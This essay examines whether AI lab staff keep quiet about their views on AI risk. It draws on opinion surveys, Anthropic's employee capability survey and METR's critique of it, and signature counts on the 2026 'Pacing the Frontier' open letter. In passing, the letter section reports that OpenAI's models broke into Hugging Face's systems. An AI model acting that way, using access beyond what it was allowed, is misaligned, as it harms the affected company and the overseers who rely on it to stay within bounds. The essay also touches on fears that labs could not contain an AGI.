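A Pew Research Center survey asked about coworkers directly. In August and September 2013, Pew interviewed 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor who had revealed the extent of government surveillance that summer. *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'*, Pew's report on the survey, notes that other polls found the public almost evenly divided over whether his leaks served the public interest. Participants said how willing they would be to discuss the subject in various settings and whether they thought the people there agreed with them. The table's last column shows what each ratio would mean if half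 of the people who did not sense agreement were willing to talk.

| Whose agreement | Increase in the odds of joining in | Share willing to talk if they sense agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coworkers | 2.92 times | 74% |
| Facebook network | 1.91 times | 66% |
| Family | 1.90 times | 66% |
| Close friends | 1.42 times | 59% |

The effect was largest at work. This partly conflicts with the idea that people are most careful with those closest to them, but it makes sense if friends will put up with an argument that a colleague would remember. Pew Research Center did not ask why people kept quiet, but it found that people were more willing to talk if they thought they knew a lot about the subject, felt strongly about it or were very interested in it. Many people at AI labs would say all three are true of them when the subject is AI.

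Online communities, like companies, have their own rules and reputations. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) collected 439 responses from members of twelve political communities on Reddit. They had a language model propose topics likely to divide each community, then asked active members which were acceptable to discuss. Participants who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were about half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority.

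That is a far bigger gap than you would expect from a correlation of .10, probably because the researchers chose divisive topics. Many earlier surveys covered national issues on which people may not have cared what their listeners thought. Similarly, a lab that holds lively debates about training methods could look open to anyone who did not ask about the subjects that divide its staff.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people were more willing to post minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content. On one large forum, 74.4% of the political links that members posted were liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. The posts made the group look more liberal than its members said they were, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from fear of being outnumbered.

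Most of these studies asked people what they would say, but an Ohio State University experiment had students talk to someone. Jeff Grabmeier of the university's news service reports that students with a minority opinion held back from explaining it to a person who held the majority view. Some later behaved in ways that contradicted their beliefs. According to Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior*, students in the minority offered fewer distinct arguments than those in the majority and sometimes changed the subject or acted uncertain. They held back to some extent even with partners who agreed with them. If lab employees soften their views in the same way, an unworried employee at a safety-branded lab and a worried one at a capabilities-focused lab could sound alike.

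### Who resists the pressure

Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer found that the opinion climate had no effect on people who were very sure of their views, which offers a way to identify the hard core. Other evidence suggests that extremity is a poor substitute for certainty. In *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019) identified the hard core by how far people's opinions were from the middle of a scale, and these people were not consistently more outspoken than others. Someone can hold an extreme opinion without being sure of it, and a person who is quite certain that the risk from AI is moderate would not look extreme on such a scale.

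Some evidence also counts against the importance of certainty. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) describes research by Wheeler and Morrison in which people were more likely to voice minority opinions when they had doubts about them. Wheeler attributed this to people trying to repair their self-doubt by expressing their opinions more often and more forcefully. Perhaps doubt has this effect only when an opinion is important to a person's identity. If so, an employee who has built her career on reducing AI risk might argue harder as her doubts grow, while a new employee with the same doubts would have no reason to.

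It is also uncertain whether fear of isolation silences everyone else. In an online experiment for a thesis, Juncosa found no significant relationship between that fear and willingness to speak. This is a single result, and people in the minority could speak up less than those in the majority even if Noelle-Neumann was wrong about the cause.

### Results that don't fit

The survey closest in subject to AI risk concerned nuclear war. Researchers took data from 22 countries on arms-control talks and the likelihood of such a war, and selected 11 where either optimists or pessimists were clearly the majority. People who knew they were in the minority talked about the chance of nuclear war more often than people in the minority who did not know it, although the theory implies they should talk less. Among people who believed they were in the minority, those who were right also talked more than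 those who were wrong.

This fits poorly with the local-majority position, because the subject was another possible catastrophe and the majority was optimistic in some countries and pessimistic in others. The researchers thought people might want to stand out, particularly in an interview. They also suggested that people go quiet because they think their side is losing ground, whatever its current size, which would match Noelle-Neumann's emphasis on trends.

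Another possible explanation is that talking about nuclear war showed people that they were outnumbered. Someone who never raises the subject can go on assuming that everyone agrees. The comparisons were also between members of the minority, so they don't show that minorities talked more than majorities. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people keep quiet when they know they are outnumbered.

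Thurre and colleagues tested which side of Europe's immigration debate was speaking out less, using surveys of 195,194 people in 15 countries between 2002 and 2016. They counted people as outspoken if they had signed a petition, worn a campaign badge or joined a lawful demonstration in the past year. Supporters of immigration were more outspoken than opponents in all 15 countries, even in Hungary and Portugal, where supporters were not the majority.

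In France, Ireland and Switzerland, supporters of immigration became less likely to speak out relative to opponents, while in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom they became more likely to. In the remaining eight countries, the relative likelihood did not change. Opponents in Germany also spoke out less, which Thurre and colleagues connect to the stigma attached to the far right because of German history.

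These results support the local-majority position insofar as people with the same opinion became less outspoken in some countries and more outspoken in others. But Thurre and colleagues had no measure of what people thought the majority believed, and would have counted a change in either direction as a spiral. They also could not tell what the petitions and demonstrations were about. Hungary and Poland may even be counterexamples, since supporters of immigration became more outspoken under right-wing governments that opposed them. Thurre and colleagues suggest that these supporters had noticed they were now in opposition, a reason for protesting that the spiral of silence leaves out.

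The study does show the danger of relying on a single survey. In France, supporters of immigration were more outspoken than opponents but were becoming quieter, a trend that one survey would have missed. In *Observing the „spiral" in the spiral of silence*, Matthes surveyed people three times about unemployment and confirmed that changes in the opinion climate went together with changes in what people expressed. Few other researchers have followed the process over time.

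People in the majority can also stay quiet. According to Environmental Health News' *Most Americans worry about climate change*, a study in the journal *PLOS Climate* found that most Americans see climate change as a major threat but rarely talk about it. Supporters of the hidden-concern position could reasonably cite this, but they would still need to show that the same thing happens among people who are paid to think about the danger.

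### Students and voters as stand-ins for colleagues

Unlike employees, students and voters don't usually risk their income by voicing an opinion, so studies of them leave out this reason for silence. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* quotes a man in information systems who was told to shut up after he raised a concern about company policies. He said he couldn't afford to risk his job and had become a "yes man". The study notes that employees are often reluctant to tell those above them anything that could seem negative or threatening.

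Pew's finding about coworkers is easier to apply to a lab because it concerns workplaces, but the topic was government surveillance, which few participants worked on. When AI engineers give an opinion about AI risk, they are also judging their own work and their colleagues'. Saying the danger is negligible implies that the safety team is wasting its time, and saying it is enormous implies that the product team is doing harm. The pressure to keep quiet could easily be stronger than it was for a conversation about Snowden.

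Other factors could make silence less common at a lab. People who work on AI tend to know the subject well and feel strongly about it, both of which made Pew's participants more willing to talk. Some labs also encourage staff to argue, and engineers can take their in-demand skills to another employer. Correlations from public surveys are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect at a lab, and might overstate or understate it.

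Selection makes the comparison harder still. Hardly anyone chooses Stanford for its policy on drinking in dormitories, so students with different opinions about alcohol end up living together more or less by accident. People do choose AI labs partly for what they believe about AI. A sceptic who joins a safety-branded lab has usually heard of its reputation and decided he can live with it, perhaps because he doesn't mind being outnumbered. He may be much harder to silence than an anti-alcohol student who never expected the subject to come up.

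## Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff

The best evidence about silence at labs would come from their staff, but no published survey of lab staff appears to have measured all three of what they privately think, what they believe the majority thinks, and what they say. The best-known survey to measure the first two drew mostly on academics.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

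*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Participants said whether they agreed with 32 statements and guessed what share of their colleagues agreed with each, choosing from five bands such as 20–40%. Of the 480 people who finished, the analysis covers the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had done so.

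| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

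The gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought faith in scaling, the idea the leading labs have bet on most heavily, was nearly three times as common among their peers as it was. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't change the finding, which is about how accurately researchers judged each other's views.

On AI risk, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some commented that they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the figure probably understates how many were seriously worried about harm. Michael and colleagues point out large mismatches between predicted and actual opinion on other questions, but mention none on this one. 58% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field, and people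 correctly guessed that opinion was divided. These results show no sign of a hidden majority on either side of the argument about risk.

Participants overestimated their colleagues' faith in the technology but underestimated their optimism about its effects. 89% thought the field had done more good than harm, and 87% expected it to in future. The average guess was more than 15 points too low for both figures. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion.

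The researchers also raise a more mundane explanation. People who aren't sure what others think tend to guess near 50%, which makes any lopsided opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Every guess in the table falls between 47% and 65%, while the true figures range from 17% to 88%.

Misjudging colleagues' views would not necessarily silence anyone. A researcher who doubted that scaling would solve everything and guessed that 47% of her colleagues disagreed still thought she was in a slight majority, so spiral of silence theory does not predict that she would keep quiet. Michael and colleagues did not ask whether participants voiced their opinions, though they speculate about it in one case. Two-thirds of participants thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, but their average guess at that share was 19 points too low. Perhaps the critics were less willing to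 say so in public, or perhaps people heard them and dismissed them as cranks.

The results are also a poor guide to what lab employees think. Only 22% of participants worked in industry, or about 70 people spread across every company in the field. Their views sometimes differed sharply from those of academics. For example, 58% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 82% of academics.

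Nobody appears to have repeated the guessing questions with AI researchers since. Other surveys have asked mainly about respondents' own views. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced systems.

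A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also measured how well AI experts knew the main ideas in AI safety, and found that those who knew least were the least worried. If that is true inside a safety-branded lab, some sceptics there may keep quiet because they expect to lose the argument, and an observer could easily mistake this for fear of isolation. But the pattern may not hold there, since sceptics constantly hear their worried colleagues' arguments.

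### Asking lab staff about their concerns

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. Participants can skip any question, including the one about where they work.

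Impostors can answer an anonymous survey of lab staff. AIWI tries to catch them by tracking how it recruited people, asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removing responses that contradict themselves. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, looking for odd patterns, even though it promises to collect no metadata. A nervous employee who notices this may decide not to take part.

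AIWI has said it will not compare or rank companies, so employees have no reason to make their own employer look better or worse than it is. That probably makes the answers more honest but less useful here, because the local-majority position is about how labs differ. A finding that 40% of staff across six companies hold back, for example, would fit either position. AIWI has promised a report on the results but does not appear to have published one by early October 2026.

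AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former insiders. A large share of them did not know or understand their company's reporting system. In an earlier anonymous survey, one person told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". That sounds more like social disapproval or a stalled career than a breach of contract. AIWI does not say how many people it heard from, and it chose the quotations to support a campaign.

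The interviews Gladstone AI conducted for a report to the US State Department have a similar limitation. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). Perrigo does not say how many of them worked at labs or how Gladstone chose them. But Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told him that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their companies were on course to avoid catastrophe. People without such concerns had much less reason to get in touch.

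One employee told Gladstone that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. Harris said that many of those who shared such worries expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they blew the whistle publicly.

This is good evidence that some worried employees keep quiet in public to protect their influence, which has little to do with feeling outnumbered. An employee whose colleagues all share her fears might do the same. Employees who stay silent for this reason presumably use their influence inside the company, so their colleagues may know exactly what they think. Gladstone also had to withhold the names of the labs to protect the people it quoted, so readers can't tell whether the worried employees worked among other worried people.

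### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about what its models could do. The questions did not cover how dangerous AI is, but the way the company collected the answers shows how an employer might steer people without meaning to.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, the company might have needed the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 4, or ASL-4. The model had outgrown most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The method was not new, since Anthropic had listed an internal survey in its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

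METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the survey worked. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, received the questions and some unpublished details from Anthropic. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

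Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then messaged the five directly to clarify what they had meant. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, as METR quotes it, they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic's risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR expected the company to correct the report.

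Several features of the survey could have pushed employees towards answering that the model was not capable enough. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and employees read at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in". That wording was even-handed but made the stakes clear. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which METR thought might anchor people to a low estimate.

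The follow-up is more troubling because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so answers could only change in the reassuring direction. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody checked. Anthropic must also have known who had given which answer, since it wrote to the five individually. An employee may well back down when a colleague asks what she meant, even if the colleague is only trying to clear up an ambiguity.

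METR took a milder view, classing the follow-up as a minor issue. It saw no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had read only summaries of them. It was more worried about the answer options, because employees who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would have given the same reply. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. It still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

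In this case, any pressure on Anthropic's staff would have favoured reassuring answers, perhaps because the company had a model to release. This complicates the predictions about safety-branded labs, because if Anthropic's staff mostly worry about AI, one might expect pressure to favour alarming answers. When a company asks its staff for an opinion, its interest in a particular decision may matter more than its general outlook.

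The count of five employees does not measure how many staff were worried, because someone who thinks a model can do a researcher's job may be pleased about it, while someone who thinks it can't may still fear its successor. Anthropic also did not ask people what they thought their colleagues would say.

Such surveys probably matter more now. Anthropic expected assessments of this kind to become much more ambiguous, and by August it was seeing signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

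### What companies say about whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys companies rather than employees. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it sent nine developers 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

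A company's written whistleblowing policy can differ greatly from what happens to people who use it. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Z.ai answered the questionnaire but had no clear channel for whistleblowers. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+ for governance and accountability, which includes whistleblowing.

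More companies are now explaining their whistleblower policies. The Information reports that OpenAI's new policy followed similar steps by Anthropic. It also reports that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic's policy was released, pointed to a conflict of interest at OpenAI, where reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against them.

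None of this measures what employees think or say, and even a perfect reporting channel would be of little use to an engineer who thinks the danger is small. AIWI defines a whistleblowing policy as a framework for people who want to report wrongdoing or risks posed by the company. Such an engineer has neither to report, unless he believes his employer is deceiving investors or regulators about the danger. The same limit applies to AIWI's survey, which asks about "concerns", and to the Gladstone interviews.

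Worried employees have hotlines, support organisations and interviewers who want to hear from them, while nobody is looking for unworried ones. This partly explains why there is so much more evidence of hidden concern than of hidden doubt, though it doesn't show that hidden doubters exist.

### A survey that could settle the question

To find out, someone would need to ask staff at every major lab the same questions at the same time. The version below covers catastrophic risk, but the survey would also need similar questions about the employer's conduct and about whether everyone should stop building more powerful systems.

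| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Private opinion | What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century? (Any percentage, or "no view") |
| Certainty | How sure are you of that answer? |
| Perceived majority | What share of your team would give a figure above 10%? What share of the whole company? |
| Speech | In the past month, have you told your team what you think? A company-wide channel? The public? |
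| Reason for silence | If you had an opinion and kept it to yourself, why? |

The survey would have to define "catastrophe", because many of the NLP researchers objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Letting people enter any percentage would avoid the problem METR found with Anthropic's answer options. Asking what people did last month is better than asking what they would do, since people may misjudge their own courage. The last question should list confidentiality, managers' reactions, colleagues' reactions, a sense of futility and lack of interest as separate answers.

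The most informative comparison would be between sceptics and equally certain worried colleagues at labs where most staff are worried, because the two positions predict different results only at those labs. The results would support the local-majority position only if the sceptics spoke up less and gave their colleagues' reactions as the reason.

A safety-branded lab may have too few sceptics for a survey to compare their openness precisely with that of other staff. Suppose 1,000 employees respond, 40 of them sceptics, and about half of all employees speak openly. A standard statistical test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 23 percentage points between the sceptics and everyone else. It would probably miss a ten-point gap, the size that surveys of the general public suggest. Combining several labs would help, provided most staff at each were worried.

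The organisers could run the test and still keep AIWI's promise not to rank companies. They would know from the answers which labs had a worried majority, and could publish the results under the labels "Lab A" and "Lab B". Readers would learn whether people go quiet when they feel outnumbered, and whether that depends on which opinion they hold, without learning how Anthropic compared with Meta.

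The organisers should also run the survey twice before publishing anything, because staff could answer differently once they know what their colleagues think. They would have to leave out most breakdowns by team or seniority. If a lab has only a handful of sceptics and a table shows that one is a senior engineer on a particular team, everyone on that team would know who it is.

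## Open letters signed by lab employees

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed the same open letter. Outsiders can observe and count signatures, while a survey can only record what employees report having said.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

Lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement, on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the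 frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls its language careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they did not want a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the drafters for separating preparation from action, avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and not spelling out the threat to human survival. People could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is. Some readers still missed the distinction between preparing to slow down and doing so. CNN's Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to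 slow the pace of development.

A signature therefore expresses fairly mild concern about risk. It doesn't show whether the signer thinks a catastrophe is likely, holds the stop view, or has any complaint about her employer.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees were circulating it among themselves before publication. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,224 a day later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

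### Signatures by employer

akrolsmir (2026) posted a plain-text copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy includes each signatory's employer, even for those who withheld their names. Later the same day, the AI researcher Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and divided each count by the number of employees that company had on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures.

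| Employer | Signatures on the saved list | Anonymous | Trask's tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | Not included |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | Not included |

The percentage for Google is the least reliable. The headcount of 10,219 is far too small for the whole company and appears to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9%. LinkedIn headcounts are also imprecise for any company, because people write their own profiles and may be slow to update them after leaving.

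Even so, the ranking looks solid. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's.

### Why the rates don't measure silence

Signing rates alone don't show that worried people speak freely at Anthropic and hold back elsewhere, though both the local-majority position and the hidden-concern position would predict this. If only people who agree with a letter sign it, the share of staff who sign depends partly on how willing they are to go on record, but also on how many agree and how many of those the organisers reach, which have nothing to do with silence.

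The invented figures below show how a difference in any one of the three could produce roughly the gap Trask found between Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What differs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private opinion | 80% agree × 50% reached × 25% willing = 10% | 27% agree × 50% reached × 25% willing = 3% |
| The organisers' reach | 60% agree × 66% reached × 25% willing = 10% | 60% agree × 22% reached × 25% willing = 3% |
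| Willingness to sign | 60% agree × 50% reached × 33% willing = 10% | 60% agree × 50% reached × 11% willing = 3% |

Private opinion almost certainly differs between the companies because of selection. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, signed in 2026 as an Anthropic employee. Each move like his raises the signing rate at the new company and lowers it at the old one.

The organisers probably also reached some labs more easily than others. Nonprofits concerned with AI safety are likely to know more people at Anthropic than in Google's advertising business, and a petition passed between colleagues will spread fastest where the first signatories work. thezvi notes that the effort seems to have concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

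Job mix matters for a similar reason. LinkedIn headcounts include recruiters and salespeople. Some of them did sign, but they presumably have less reason than researchers to care how fast AI research is automated. If OpenAI employs proportionally more of them, its signing rate would be lower even if researchers at the two companies felt and acted the same way.

More than 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed by that evening, although their chief executive had. Many of them probably hadn't seen the letter, planned to sign it later, or never sign petitions, so the missing signatures do not show that most staff disagreed with him and were afraid to say so. The same applies to the 97% at OpenAI who had not signed.

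### Signing what the employer has endorsed

Anthropic endorsed the letter the day it came out. The company had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI work, so its staff knew its position. OpenAI also backed the letter. Its chief scientist and chief research officer signed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview the same day that companies might have to pace AI development.

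When a letter agrees with the employer's position, an employee who fears disapproval can sign it as comfortably as one who doesn't care about it. Her signature is therefore not evidence that she is free to dissent. To learn whether she is, an observer would have to see what happens when she disagrees.

The endorsements could even have led people with doubts to sign. An Anthropic employee who thought the danger was overblown might have seen the chief executive, several co-founders and her own manager on the list, and added her name because she lost nothing by signing. Nine in ten of her colleagues did not sign, so her absence would hardly have stood out across the company, but it might have stood out on a small safety team where everyone else had signed.

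Google and Meta did not endorse the letter. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, and Meta declined to comment to CNN. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter on the same day that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

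Meta's 62 signatures are therefore better evidence than Anthropic's 546 that employees are free to disagree with management, but they are not very strong evidence. Many of the Meta signatories work on safety, security or risk evaluation, where worrying about risks is part of the job, and Zhao's name gave the others some protection. Some may also have signed before they knew what Zuckerberg would say.

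### The 2024 letter on California's AI bill

In September 2024, lab employees signed a letter that openly contradicted several of their employers. The letter supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models and protect employees who speak up about the risks. The state legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill on 9 September. Newsom vetoed it.

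OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had expressed concerns about an earlier version. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, and DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* described his letter as apparent support. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters of the bill, Anthropic thought the bill was good on balance and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, praised it.

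Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signatories and cites a count of 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill. That count apparently excludes anonymous signatories, whose number Tech.co does not give. The table compares the 37 with the named signatories on the 28 July 2026 copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list.

| Employer | SB 1047 signatories, 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, 2026 | Employer's response in 2026 |
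|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 272 | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 19 (DeepMind only) | 124 | Took no clear position |
| Meta | 3 | 51 | Declined to comment |

The 37 people in the first column publicly opposed their employer's position on a bill it was trying to stop. Fifteen of them worked at OpenAI, so employees there could voice concern under their own names in 2024, a few months after the dispute over the company's non-disparagement agreements. The small number fits the view that employees hide their concerns, but it could also mean that few people at these companies liked this particular bill, since an engineer can be frightened of AI and still think a state law is the wrong way to regulate it.

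The number of signatories at OpenAI and Meta grew about seventeen- or eighteenfold between 2024 and 2026. If endorsement were the main reason for the surge, OpenAI's count should have grown much more than Meta's. But Meta had only three signatories in 2024, too few for a reliable comparison, since three more would have halved its growth. The companies had also hired many people by 2026, models had become far more capable, and the 2026 request was milder than support for a specific law, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from people feeling freer to speak.

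### Anonymous signatures

Some people agreed with the 2026 letter but signed it anonymously. They are a clearer example of unspoken views than people who never signed, because their opinion is known. OpenAI and Meta had the lowest shares of anonymous signers among the four big employers, at 18%. They should have had the highest if fear at capabilities-focused labs were the main reason for anonymity.

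Anthropic's share was 24%. Its 128 anonymous signatories had little reason to fear that management would disagree with them, since management had endorsed the letter. They may have wanted to avoid reporters, online abuse or the attention of future employers, so anonymity seems to be a poor measure of whether employees fear their own company.

Google's 35% rate of anonymous signing is harder to dismiss as chance. If Google and Anthropic employees were equally inclined to withhold their names, a gap this large would arise only about three times in a thousand. Google did not endorse the letter, which may have made its staff more cautious. If they would have withheld their names at Anthropic's rate had Google fully endorsed it, that caution would account for about 21 of Google's 67 anonymous signatures. But Meta did not endorse the letter either, and its signatories were no more likely than OpenAI's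 to withhold their names.

The share of signatories who are anonymous also leaves out the people who were most afraid, because someone who doesn't trust the organisers to protect her identity will not sign at all. A company that terrified its staff could therefore have a short list of signatories who all used their own names.

### No signatures from xAI

Nobody on the saved list, named or anonymous, gave xAI as their employer. A day later, when 1,224 people had signed, thezvi called the company conspicuously missing. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since at Google's signing rate of 1.9%, every 1,000 xAI employees would have produced about 19 signatures.

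That calculation assumes that xAI's staff had the same opportunity to sign. If the organisers knew nobody at xAI and no employee passed the letter on, one would expect no signatures, whatever its staff believed. Employees may also have disagreed with the letter or feared the consequences of signing it. Musk's position doesn't settle the matter, since he had praised SB 1047 and, as Gold reports, recently endorsed an international standards body for AI.

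xAI's count might also stay at zero even if its employees were not unusually afraid. Anonymous entries name the employer, so the first person to sign from xAI would have revealed to colleagues that one of them had signed, and they might have tried to guess who, whereas an anonymous OpenAI employee was one of 58. That risk did not stop everyone, since Mistral, Imbue and humans& each had a single anonymous signatory.

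### Doubts among the signatories

Seventy people on the saved list left comments, which the website describes as made in a personal capacity. Several are unenthusiastic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated AI research was the right thing to focus on, and hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

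Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the current pace of development was dangerous yet, but that it could become dangerous within a couple of years. He is not a sceptic about the risk, but his statement is a small piece of evidence that an employee of a safety-branded lab can publicly say he is less alarmed than some of his colleagues.

The commenters doubt the remedy, its timing or the government that would apply it, but none of their comments expresses scepticism about the risk itself. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction could not honestly have signed a statement that calls it real.

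Other comments expressed much more alarm than the letter did. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll mentioned an indefinite ban on AI development as something the world might urgently want. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google said he worried that his employer was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

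At least some people at OpenAI and Google could state strong fears under their own names, which is evidence against any claim that these companies had silenced concern completely. Someone who thinks employees hide their concerns could reply that the fears surfaced only when senior people were willing to sign, and that nobody knows how long the commenters had kept them private.

The view that labs should stop came up mainly in a softened form. Carroll and Clyde both wanted any slowdown to be coordinated or negotiated, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". It is much easier to keep working at a lab while holding that opinion than after arguing that one's own company should stop now, whatever its rivals do. The letter was about competitive pressure, so it gave nobody a natural opening to make that argument.

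### The letter as a change in the climate

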